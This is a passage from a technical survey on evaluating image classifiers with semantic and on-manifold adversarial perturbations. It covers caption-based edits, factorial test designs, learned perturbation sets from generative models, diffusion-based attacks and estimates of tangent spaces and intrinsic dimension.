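4. An image generator redraws the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping everything else as similar as possible.
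5. A second filter removes images whose change doesn't match the change in the caption.

On 15 ImageNet classes, the edits lowered the accuracy of four networks by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Redrawing the photographs without an edit barely changed accuracy, so the redrawing itself did not cause the drop. Background changes had the largest effect. One edit replaced the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers, and ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled. Human raters found the original label still plausible for 95% of a sample of edited images, so wrong labels on the rest may explain part of the drop.

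Other edits changed attributes that weren't in their captions. An edit meant to turn a woman into a lifeguard also changed her apparent gender and made her muscular. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, deliberately created this problem with a drawing program whose "style" setting also changed an object's size. Compared with a version in which style didn't affect size, the classifier appeared about three times as sensitive to style and about a third as sensitive to size. Real image generators have no such version for comparison.

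There is newer evidence on one factor, lighting. *Shedding Light* (2026) used a grey sphere as a probe and found that the better image generators lit it consistently at different places in a scene. The tests included no outdoor scenes or scenes with several light sources, so they provide little evidence that a generator can simulate conditions such as street lighting.

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generated images from combinations of words, without starting from a photograph. Their template for minivans had slots for viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these with 16 images each, choosing them so that every trio of settings from three different factors appeared at least once.

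The search found that some networks classify small orange minivans as snowplows when they are seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest. One vision transformer did so for 300 of 1,000 such images, although it labelled minivans consistently when only one factor changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are often orange and photographed in snow, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing.

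They also found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. The networks classified between six and eight of them as snowplows, so the weakness is not limited to synthetic images. However, the error rate on synthetic images did not reliably predict the rate on photographs. ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on only 1% of the synthetic images but on six of the 16 photographs.

Since then, the text itself has come to define the perturbation set. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, write the attack as

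find x′ in S(Text) such that M(x′) is in A(Text)

where S(Text) contains every image that fits an instruction such as "a realistic image of a canoe", M is the classifier, and A(Text) contains the answers that count as wrong. No original photograph is needed. As a diffusion model draws the image, the attack repeatedly forecasts the finished picture, computes the classifier's loss on that forecast, and adjusts the half-finished image to raise the loss. A limit keeps the result close to what the model would have drawn without interference.

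Hu and colleagues took two precautions to avoid overstating the success rate. The generator must also supply a similar, harmless image, and an attack counts only if the classifier labels that image correctly. In a stricter version of the test, the classifier must also get the broad category wrong, so mistaking one kind of shark for another does not count. Attacks designed on ResNet-50 and tested on six networks, including ResNet-50, succeeded on average 62.0% of the time with ordinary labels and 47.9% with broad ones. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 47.4% and 34.9%. A 3D version succeeded 92.2% of the time, but the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the 3D objects before any attack, so this result covers only a small and perhaps unusual minority of them.

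In practice nobody can list the contents of S(Text), and the search covers only a small region around one generated picture. The instruction also doesn't determine how the attack alters that picture. In two of the published examples, the attack added fog to a castle and changed the light on a jellyfish, and someone had to look at the pictures to identify these changes. To get results by factor, an evaluator could vary the instruction systematically, as Metzen and colleagues do, and run this kind of attack within each combination of factor values.

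### Testing 25 combinations out of 125

Suppose we vary images of minivans by three factors with five levels each: viewpoint (front, rear, left, right, above), colour (white, black, red, blue, orange) and background (street, beach, forest, desert, snow). This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells. Network A labels 96% of images correctly in each of 124 cells, but none in the cell for orange minivans seen from the rear in snow. Network B mislabels every image in the 25 rear-view cells and labels 96% correctly in each of the other 100.

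| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst cell | 0% | 0% |
| All 125 cells | 95.2% | 76.8% |
| Rear views | 92.2% | 0% |
| Orange minivans | 92.2% | 76.8% |
| Snowy backgrounds | 92.2% | 76.8% |

A search for the single worst case returns the same result for both networks. The worst case may be all that matters if an attacker controls the scene. But the owner of a car park camera would much prefer network A, and a developer repairing network B needs to know that colour and background are irrelevant.

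The evaluator can learn this from 25 of the 125 cells, chosen so that every pair of levels from different factors appears together exactly once. The evaluator numbers the levels of each factor from 0 to 4, then adds the viewpoint and colour numbers for each combination of the two, subtracting 5 if the sum exceeds 4. The result is the background number for that combination. Five of the 25 cells are rear views. Network B fails in those five and no others, and its average over the 25 cells is again 76.8%.

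Network A's weakness is harder to find. Only one of the 25 cells has an orange minivan seen from the rear, and with randomly assigned numbers there is a one-in-five chance that its background is snow. Otherwise, network A appears to have no weakness. Covering every trio of levels would reveal the weakness, but with only three factors that means testing all 125 cells. Covering trios takes fewer cells than testing every combination only when there are more factors, as in the minivan study.

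Sarkar proposes still smaller designs, such as 8 of the 32 combinations of five two-level factors, followed by an analysis of variance. For each factor, this computes

F = variation in loss between the factor's levels ÷ variation in loss within them

so a large F means that the factor has a clear effect on the loss. In a test on simple drawn scenes, F was 89.8 for how cluttered the background was and 1.5 for the material of the objects. The network had learned from biased data to rely on backgrounds, and the analysis exposed this. However, Sarkar computed these values from 400 scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how well an eight-image design would work. Analysing one factor at a time can also miss failures that depend on a combination, and in a design that small an apparent effect of one factor may really come from two others acting together.

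### The list of factors

Sampling within the product space is systematic, in that the evaluator can state which combinations the test could draw, how often it drew each one, and which it never drew. But choosing the factors still takes judgement. Prabhu and colleagues say that their five types of edit are not exhaustive. Alcorn and colleagues varied pose thoroughly but used only white light from above, so their small lighting effect is weak evidence of how a low sun or a coloured street lamp would change the results. Choosing the range of each factor also takes judgement, as the gap between the two pose studies suggests.

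A factor list produces tests that its designers never thought of, although it can look like another hand-picked suite. The designers can write down "orange", "rear view" and "snow" without having snowplows in mind. For ImageNet-UA, however, someone had to think of each of the eight attacks separately.

Other people can also audit a list of named factors. A road engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can read the minivan template and see that time of day is missing. Metzen and colleagues call the set of combinations an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system has to work. They leave its definition to experts in the application. If the manufacturer has written those conditions down, an auditor can compare them with the list of factors line by line.

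The list can grow as well. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that accuracy on a coffee mug fell whenever its inside was visible. They suspected that the network expected to see coffee there, so they wrote a new control that filled the mug with water, milk, coffee or a mixture. The network's answer stayed the same for all the liquids in only 20.7% of the camera positions. Going from the idea to the result took one person less than a day. (The mug was a difficult object to begin with. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the network recognised it only 13.4% of the time.)

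In that case, an existing factor, the viewpoint, revealed the missing one. The test may not reveal a missing factor that is unrelated to those on the list, because it holds that factor constant. Some differences between images are also hard to put into words. Metzen and colleagues give the example of images that share a particular geometric layout, which a text prompt may not be able to specify. The argument for auditing is therefore strongest when a system has a written specification and its conditions of use are easy to name. An app that tags whatever photographs people upload has no such specification, so its auditors can only compare the list with their own idea of what matters.

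## Learning an attack family from data

A generative model learns from example images how images vary, so nobody has to describe the variations first. The evaluator trains or downloads a generator, and the attack family consists of the changes that generator can make. The choice of training images then determines which factors the family includes.

### One generator per class

Stutz and colleagues built a simple version for small images of characters, clothes and faces. The attack encodes an image x as z = enc(x) and looks for the small latent change ζ that the classifier f handles worst:

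maximise ℓ(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

With η = 0.3, each latent number can move by up to 0.3 in either direction. The learned generators had ten latent numbers, so the attack searched ten dimensions, compared with 784 for a pixel attack on a 28 × 28 image.

A latent ball around a handwritten 5 may contain some 6s, which a classifier should label as 6s. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original class is still the most probable one under the true distribution of images. That distribution is unknown, so they approximated the condition by training a separate encoder and decoder for each class. A decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s, but it takes human raters to confirm this.

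In one of the four datasets, FONTS, the true generator is known. Software draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them, so the latent vector is simply the list of settings. The other three are EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CelebA (faces, which the classifier sorts into male and female). Stutz and colleagues make four claims:

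1. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold.
2. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, and a learned generator can find them.
3. Robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images from the same source.
4. Better generalisation does not make a given type of network less robust to ordinary attacks.

The evidence for the second claim comes largely from looking at the images. One successful attack removed the tail of an 8, another removed the collar of a pullover, and several made letters bolder. Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. On CelebA, most of them looked unrealistic because the generators could not generate faces well enough.

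### Why ordinary attacks leave at right angles

To test the first claim, Stutz and colleagues searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each attacked image. On FONTS, they varied the transformation settings and kept the letter and typeface fixed. EMNIST has no known generator, so they searched the flat surface through an image's 50 nearest neighbours instead. On FONTS, the nearest point was almost always the original image, so the distance from the attacked image to the manifold was about the size of the perturbation.

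The angle follows from the Pythagorean theorem. A perturbation that goes 3 units along a flat surface and 4 units away from it is 5 units long but ends only 4 units from the surface. If a perturbation of that length ends 5 units from the surface, it must be perpendicular to it.

This is partly because almost every direction here, as on CIFAR-10, is nearly perpendicular to the surface. Even with the 50-dimensional surface on EMNIST, a random perturbation would end about 97% of its own length away from the surface. A near-right angle is therefore weak evidence that attacks prefer perpendicular directions.

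Training gives a better reason to expect this preference. The classifier was trained on thousands of shifted and rotated letters, so its predictions are fairly stable under those changes. But some background pixels have the same value in every training image, so training never corrects mistakes caused by changing them. Stutz and colleagues argue that moving an image off the manifold should be the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier.

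### What a test on the manifold measures

For the third claim, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared each network's test error with the success rate of the latent attack. On FONTS and EMNIST, both fell together as the training set grew. The correlation was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like the network's real mistakes. They argue that an on-manifold image could have appeared in the test set, so a mistake on it is an ordinary test error on an image that happened not to be included.

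If "on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization", a latent test may add little information, because an evaluator could get much the same ranking of networks from a large ordinary test set without training a generator.

The two measures can still give different results, because test error is an average and the latent attack searches for the worst case near each image. Suppose classifiers A and B both mislabel 1% of images. A's mistakes are all on a few strange-looking digits, and it classifies everything near the other digits correctly. B has a small pocket of mistakes near every digit. Both score 99% on random test images, but a perfect latent attack leaves A at about 99% and B at 0%. The networks in this experiment differed mainly in how much training data they had, so the experiment doesn't show how often two architectures differ in this way.

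The benefit of training on the latent attacks also depends heavily on the generator. This training reduced test error substantially on FONTS, less on EMNIST, and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was a poorer match. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the learned generator with six hand-written transformation parameters and again trained on the worst case, the benefit returned on both datasets, so for simple images a few hand-written parameters worked better than a learned family.

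The fourth claim limits what we can infer about pixel attacks from a latent score. With ordinary training, more data lowered the test error but barely changed the success rate of pixel attacks.

### Learning one kind of change from pairs

A generator trained on a whole class mixes every kind of variation that the class contains. An evaluator who wants to test only lighting needs a generator that changes only lighting. Wong and Kolter train one on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a VAE whose decoder also receives the original image. Training involves three networks:

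1. The encoder sees both images of a pair and returns a narrow distribution of latent vectors that describes the change.
2. The decoder g takes a vector z from that distribution, together with the original x, and tries to reproduce x̃.
3. The prior network sees only x and predicts where the latent vectors for its altered versions will lie. Training penalises the gap between this prediction and the encoder's distribution.

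The perturbation set is then

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

with z measured from the centre that the prior network predicts, in units of the predicted spread. Because the decoder already has the original image, it only has to learn the change, which avoids the usual blurriness of VAEs. To set ε, Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and take the largest latent length they find. They would rather have a set that is too large than one that leaves out real perturbations.

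They want the set to have two properties. The necessary subset property requires some image in S(x) to lie within a small distance δ of the real altered image x̃. This matters for worst-case tests, because an attack can't find a change that the set doesn't contain. The sufficient likelihood property requires random draws of z to give x̃ a high enough probability, which matters when the evaluator samples the family to estimate an average.

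### What the theorems guarantee

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained model has both properties. Let e be an upper bound on the decoder's average squared error when z comes from the encoder's distribution. Take a ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of that distribution. Some z in the ball must have a squared error of at most e/(1 − α), because if every point in the ball had a larger error, the average would exceed e. For a ball that contains half the distribution, the limit is 2e. However, the ball used in the test is centred on the prior's prediction, so the theorem requires a larger radius when the encoder and the prior disagree.

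The second theorem bounds the average error over the ball by e/(1 − α) times a factor H. This factor grows exponentially with the disagreement and the radius, so the bound can be very weak.

Both theorems apply only to pairs that the trained networks handle well. If the training pairs show blur and the evaluator wants to test snow, e may be large, and the theorems then guarantee almost nothing. Neither theorem establishes whether an altered image keeps its label.

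They also don't rule out absurd images in S(x). Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero everywhere except for a triangular spike of height a and width 2/a². With a = 100, the average error is below 0.01 but the peak is 100. Random sampling would almost never hit the spike, but an attack that searches for high classifier loss might, since classifiers often fail on strange images.

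### Results on corruptions and lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter learned a perturbation set from 12 common corruptions at their highest severity, including blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. This gave 600,000 altered training images. They then attacked several networks inside the learned set at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which enclose 25%, 50% and 75% of the encoded corruptions. Accuracies are in per cent:

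| Training | Clean | The 12 corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst case, 2.7 | Worst case, 3.9 | Worst case, 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random images from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| On latent attacks | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
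| On L∞ pixel attacks | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

When the attack searches the learned set at the largest radius, the accuracy of the network trained on corrupted images falls from 87.7% to 17.8%. The network trained on latent attacks keeps 55.6%, but its training used the same generator as the test. The three new corruptions make a fairer comparison because neither the generator nor the network was trained on them. On these, the network trained on latent attacks is 4.9 points more accurate than the one trained on corrupted images. However, the new corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, are similar to the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the benefit extends to very different changes.

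The radius also determines which corruptions are in the test, because each corruption occupies its own range of latent distances. At radius 5, the set includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost, snow, elastic warping and glass blur. A classifier that is robust at radius 5 could still fail on foggy images, so an evaluator should report both the radius and the corruptions it includes.

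The lighting experiment used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained under one lighting condition labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly on ordinary test images, but only 14.9% under the worst lighting in the full learned set. Training on all the real lighting conditions raised these figures to 45.2% and 27.1%, while training on latent attacks raised them to 41.7% and 35.4%. At the full radius, dark shadows partly hide the objects in some generated images, so part of the remaining error may be unavoidable.

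A learned set also allows proofs that don't depend on an attack finding the worst image. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark that joins a generator of sheared digits to an MNIST classifier. The competing programs try to prove that the classifier is right on every image the generator can make from a given latent ball. The proof covers only the generator's shears, which may not include every real shear.

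### Training without pairs

Pairs are hard to collect for some changes, such as snow, where someone has to photograph the same street sign from the same spot on a clear day and a snowy one. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) need only two unlabelled collections, one of signs in sunshine and one of signs in snow. They train a model G(x, δ) to turn sunny images x and random values of δ into images distributed like the snowy collection. The variable δ is a set of eight numbers between 0 and 1, and changing them might turn a dusting of snow into a blizzard. For a given x, the perturbation set contains every image G(x, δ). Training on such images improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over baseline methods on parts of ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs.

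With unpaired data, the two collections may differ in ways the evaluator didn't intend. If most of the snowy photographs come from a town with older signs, the model may learn to age the signs as well as cover them in snow. A classifier that does poorly on old signs would then appear to do poorly on snow. Paired data avoids this problem because both images in a pair show the same sign.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, removed the mismatch between data and generator by changing the data. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic images, on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. For each photograph they then searched for the latent vector whose image matched it best, and used the reconstructions as a new dataset. Every clean image in it lies exactly on the generator's manifold. They trained versions of ResNet-50 on it with these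 results, in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under pixel attack (L∞, 4/255) | Under latent attack (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| On pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| On latent attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| On both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Training on only pixel attacks or only latent attacks helped mainly against the kind used in training. Training on both also did best on all seven attacks that none of the networks had trained on. Under fog, for example, the network trained on both had 31.8% accuracy, compared with 19.8% for the one trained on pixel attacks and 22.4% for the one trained on latent attacks.

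### Pretrained diffusion models

Recent methods often start from a pretrained diffusion model, so the evaluator needs no training images. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes a common procedure. The attack first runs the denoising process backwards to find a latent vector that regenerates a given photograph. It then computes the classifier's loss on the regenerated image and backpropagates through the denoising steps to update the latent vector. Extra terms in the objective preserve the photograph's structure.

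*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) avoids most of that computation by changing only the compressed representation that a diffusion model's autoencoder produces. The decoder turns these changes into smooth patterns that span many pixels. The attack therefore suits tests of realistic variation but doesn't cover fine noise.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a related attack that includes a realism check, though it targets agents that choose actions rather than image classifiers. It trains a diffusion model on ordinary observations and a separate autoencoder that detects unrealistic ones, then uses the autoencoder to steer the attack away from them. A similar detector could help an image test avoid the absurd images that Wong and Kolter's theorems allow.

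The methods differ most in the data they need and in what that data leaves out:

| Method | Data it needs | What it cannot generate |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | Labelled images, with enough of each class to train its own generator | Variation missing from that class's images |
| Wong and Kolter | Pairs with and without the change | Kinds of change missing from the pairs, except blends of those present |
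| Robey and colleagues | Two collections that differ in the chosen condition | Changes that don't distinguish the collections |
| Lin and colleagues | Photographs of the classes under test | Details that StyleGAN loses in reconstruction |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | None beyond the pretrained model | Fine pixel noise, and whatever the model's training images lacked |

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because an evaluator can look through a few thousand pairs but could hardly do the same for the training set of a large diffusion model.

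### The generator's blind spots

Anyone who reads the list of attacks in a hand-picked suite can see if snow is missing. A learned generator has no such list, so an evaluator may sample its latent space evenly and report a precise score without noticing that a whole kind of variation, such as snow, is missing.

Generators also lose detail in images like those they were trained on. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the ordinarily trained network had 74.7% accuracy on StyleGAN's reconstructions but 67.2% on the original photographs, so the two clearly differed in ways that affected its predictions. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds the same weakness in an earlier GAN-based attack, and also finds that the attack's latent space has too few dimensions. It proposes a residual mechanism that reduces the reconstruction errors and can as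 much as double the number of dimensions. A simple precaution is to run the classifier on the unaltered reconstruction first. If the classifier already misclassifies it, the latent change did not cause the failure.

For larger gaps, the evaluator can measure how closely the generator reproduces real altered images not used in training. Wong and Kolter search S(x) for the image nearest to x̃, starting from the encoder's estimate and taking 50 gradient steps. The mean squared error was about 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting in new scenes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means a typical value is off by about 0.07, or 18 levels out of 255. The set can therefore contain a close approximation of a foggy photograph without containing the exact image.

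The same measurement can show that the generator has failed to learn one kind of change. Suppose an evaluator collects fifty pairs for rain and fifty for snow, and the mean squared error between the original and altered photographs is 0.040 for both. If the generator reproduces the rainy photographs with an error of 0.006, it has captured 85% of the difference. If its error on the snowy ones is 0.038, it has captured only 5%, and the test effectively contains no snow. The evaluator doesn't necessarily need many images. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter learned rotations, shifts and changes of size about as accurately from one altered copy per digit as from an unlimited supply.

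Someone still has to think of snow before collecting the pairs. Generators that can reconstruct photographs offer a way around this. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas et al., 2019) analyses a defence that searches for the generated image nearest to each input and rejects the input as unnatural if the two are too far apart. An evaluator can run the same search on photographs from the system's real surroundings and look at the worst reconstructions. If many of them show snow, the evaluator has found a blind spot without having to think of it in advance. The search will still miss small details that hardly change the distance, even if they affect the classification.

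Jalal and colleagues also suggest that a good generator could protect against attacks it can't produce. Suppose every real image is within η of some generated image, and an attacker moves a real image by at most ε. By the triangle inequality, the generated images nearest to the original and to the attacked version are then at most 2η + 2ε apart. They conclude that a classifier that assigns the same label to all generated pairs this close is also robust near real images. But this follows only if the classifier replaces every input with its nearest generated image before classifying it. An ordinary classifier takes the attacked image itself as input, and may label it differently from a generated image very close to it. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues' network trained on latent attacks had only 0.25% accuracy under pixel attacks, even though η was exactly zero for their clean images.

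Another reply is to use several generators, so that one can produce changes that another misses. If three generators each have a 20% chance of missing a given change, and their gaps are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. But generators trained on the same photographs will share many gaps, so the true figure could be close to 20%.

There seems to be no direct test of how much different generators' gaps overlap. The closest comparison is in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026), which pulls each step of a pixel attack back towards the manifold before computing the next gradient. It does this with a diffusion model, a denoising network or simple resizing. Two versions of Stable Diffusion raised the attack's success rate on other networks by about 4 to 5 points over resizing. The choice of model therefore affects the attack's strength,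 but the experiment doesn't show whether the models produce different kinds of change. A 3D renderer or a hand-written snow attack doesn't depend on the same training photographs, so adding one would probably close more gaps than adding another diffusion model.

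## Sampling directions on the manifold

A generator with 128 latent numbers can change a photograph in 128 independent directions and in endless mixtures of them, so a test can only try a sample. The evaluator therefore needs a fixed procedure for drawing directions:

1. Find the latent vector z whose image G(z) best matches the photograph, and check that the classifier still labels G(z) correctly.
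2. Estimate the tangent space at G(z), as a list of k patterns of pixel change, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.
3. Draw a random mixture of these patterns (a direction), or several mixtures that together span a small subspace.
4. Set the step size t, the largest distance that the image may move.
5. Search. Along a single direction, try several distances up to t, forwards and backwards. In a subspace, run PGD over the mixtures that move the image by at most t.
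6. Record the photograph, the direction, the classifier's answer and the smallest distance at which the answer became wrong. Record the draws that found no failure too.

The first step, finding a latent vector that reproduces the image, can fail even with a good generator. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) searched for latent vectors of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. They measured the mismatch with LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by the responses of a trained network and roughly follows human judgements of similarity. The best matches had an average distance of 0.162 for ImageNet photographs and 0.144 for images that BigGAN itself had generated. Since the generated images have an exact latent vector, much of the mismatch probably comes from the search. A poor reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems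 that the generator cannot produce an image, and the evaluator should repeat the search from new starting points before concluding that it cannot.

### Singular vectors of the decoder's Jacobian

The Jacobian J of a decoder is a table with one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent number. Each column gives the rates at which the pixel values change as its latent number rises. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han et al., 2025) uses the fact that these columns span the tangent space if none is a combination of the others.

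The columns usually overlap. One latent number might make a handwritten 7 lean, while another makes it both lean and thicken. The singular value decomposition separates them:

J = U Σ Vᵀ

The singular value decomposition pairs each latent direction vᵢ with a pattern of pixel changes uᵢ and a singular value σᵢ. To first order, a latent step of length 1 along vᵢ moves the image by σᵢ along uᵢ. The patterns uᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as step 2 of the procedure requires.

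The evaluator can also use this basis to split a classifier's pixel gradient into a tangent part and a normal part. The cosine between a random vector in d pixel dimensions and a k-dimensional tangent space is typically √(k/d). In tests on face images, Peng and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinarily trained classifiers were only slightly better aligned with the tangent space than a random vector would be. A search on the manifold therefore discards most of the pixel gradient.

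Backpropagating through the generator discards the part of the gradient normal to the manifold, but it also biases the search towards directions with large singular values. If g is the pixel gradient, a gradient step in z moves the image in the direction J Jᵀ g, which multiplies the part of g along each uᵢ by σᵢ². With singular values of 10 and 1, the step is 100 times larger along the first direction even if both directions affect the loss equally. PGD over mixtures of the uᵢ avoids this bias.

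On a small graphics card, Wang and Ponce needed 69 seconds to compute the decomposition at one point in BigGAN's latent space and 221 seconds at one point in StyleGAN2's. However, the directions that change the image quickly at one point tend to do so elsewhere. The correlation between points averaged 0.93 for BigGAN but only 0.62 to 0.73 for the input spaces of the StyleGAN2 models. An evaluator short of time could average the results from a few points and reuse them, with more confidence for BigGAN than for StyleGAN2.

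### Principal components of perturbed images

For a diffusion model, the Jacobian runs through every denoising step, so computing it takes a great deal of time and memory. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoEdit*, estimate tangent directions from sample images instead:

1. Generate an image x from starting noise z, without adding randomness on the way.
2. Add a little random noise to z, generate the new image, and repeat this to get, say, ten images.
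3. Subtract x from each of them, and then subtract the average difference.
4. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the patterns that account for most of the variation among the differences.

This works because each difference is, to first order, J times the perturbation. The perturbations have equal variance in every latent direction, so the variance of the differences along uᵢ is proportional to σᵢ². PCA therefore approximates the leading patterns of the singular value decomposition without computing J. With few images, PCA can easily miss the weak patterns.

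Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the subspace they find tilts away from the true tangent space. The bound tightens as the generated images get closer to the manifold, as the manifold gets flatter and as the perturbations shrink. It loosens if the perturbations barely move the image along the manifold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the subspace fills the tangent space, and a subspace found from ten images often can't. Subtracting the average from ten images leaves differences that span at most nine dimensions, so covering a 40-dimensional tangent space would take at least 41 perturbed images. In the published timings, ten images took 8.4 seconds and twenty took 18.9, so 41 would take around 40 seconds.

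On a two-dimensional toy problem with a known tangent, GeoEdit estimated the tangent more accurately than a Jacobian-based method did. For photographs, the true tangent space is unknown, and the evidence for GeoEdit's estimate is that edits along the estimated directions look smooth and coherent.

GeoEdit follows the manifold's curve by alternating small tangent steps with a correction, which adds a little noise and removes it in five denoising steps. The correction failed at step sizes above about 90; the usual size is 5 to 10. In another test, Zhang and colleagues followed a raw pixel gradient without projecting it onto the tangent space, and the correction removed most of the change. An evaluator who uses this method should record the classifier's prediction after the correction, because the correction may undo a failure found earlier.

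Both estimators describe the generator's manifold, which may differ from the manifold of real photographs. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik et al., 2025) models the effect of training as smoothing what a diffusion model learns from its examples. In small experiments, different kinds of smoothing produced different manifolds through the same training points. Two diffusion models trained on the same photographs could therefore have different tangent spaces.

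### Directions for a single concept

The directions so far can change anything in the picture, whereas someone testing a dog classifier may want to vary only the dog. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, find such directions in text-to-image diffusion models. These models represent each word of the prompt by a list of numbers, called its embedding. The method works as follows:

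1. Generate 10,000 images from one prompt, such as "A picture of a dog".
2. Pick two of them, add heavy noise to the first, and let the model predict the clean image.
3. Compute the squared difference between this prediction and the second image, and then its gradient with respect to the embedding of "dog". The gradient shows how to change the embedding so that the prediction moves towards the second image.
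4. Repeat for 10,000 pairs, and extract the main directions with PCA or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each gradient from a few reusable directions.

Skierś and colleagues first tested the method on drawings of shapes whose true directions they knew. Squares varied only in colour (three dimensions), triangles also in size (four), and circles also in position (six). The method estimated three dimensions for squares, four for triangles and eight for circles. The recovered subspaces contained 94% to 97% of the true ones, though for circles about 27% of the recovered subspace lay outside the true one.

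Large models such as SDXL have no known directions to compare the discovered ones with. In the SDXL experiment, the discovered directions changed the images about three times as much as random embedding directions of the same length, according to DreamSim, a learned measure of visual difference. A vision-language model that compared pairs of steered images identified the intended attribute as the main difference in about 97% of pairs. However, changing one word's embedding can also affect how the image model depicts the other words in the prompt.

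ELROND's directions apply to all the images the model can generate for "dog", so they are not the tangent space at a particular photograph. To use them in a test, the evaluator has to keep the starting noise fixed and change only the embedding. Otherwise, the original and modified images will also differ for reasons unrelated to the direction being tested.

### How many directions there are

The evaluator also has to choose k, and the natural choice is the intrinsic dimension of the images. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. In a space of dimension D, doubling the radius around a point takes in about 2^D times as many neighbours. In high dimensions, most neighbours therefore lie at nearly the same distance. If Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest of q neighbours,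 the estimate at one image is

D = 1 ÷ (average of ln(T_q / Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, q − 1)

so an average of 0.05 gives 20 dimensions. Depending on the number of neighbours, Pope and colleagues obtained 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values. As a check, they generated images from a GAN with only ten latent numbers free to vary, and the estimates settled around ten.

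That check doesn't rule out large errors in higher dimensions, where distance-based estimates tend to be too low. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, applied a leading estimator that uses both distances and angles to artificial data with 70 dimensions, and got an estimate of 22.8. The points differed in overall amplitude, much as photographs differ in contrast, and this distorted the angles. A version of the estimator that accounted for the distortion gave 66.7.

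Diffusion models offer another way to estimate the manifold's dimension. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, start from an image with a little added noise. The model's correction points back to the manifold in a normal direction. Counting the independent corrections gives the number of normal dimensions, and the remaining dimensions are tangent. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports diffusion-based estimates of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, far above Pope and colleagues' 7 to 13. *Spread Flows for Manifold Modelling* (2021) uses another kind of generative model and reports 11 to 14 dimensions for MNIST but about 2,700 for face images with 3,072 pixel values. Pope and colleagues had estimated 9 to 26 for the same faces.

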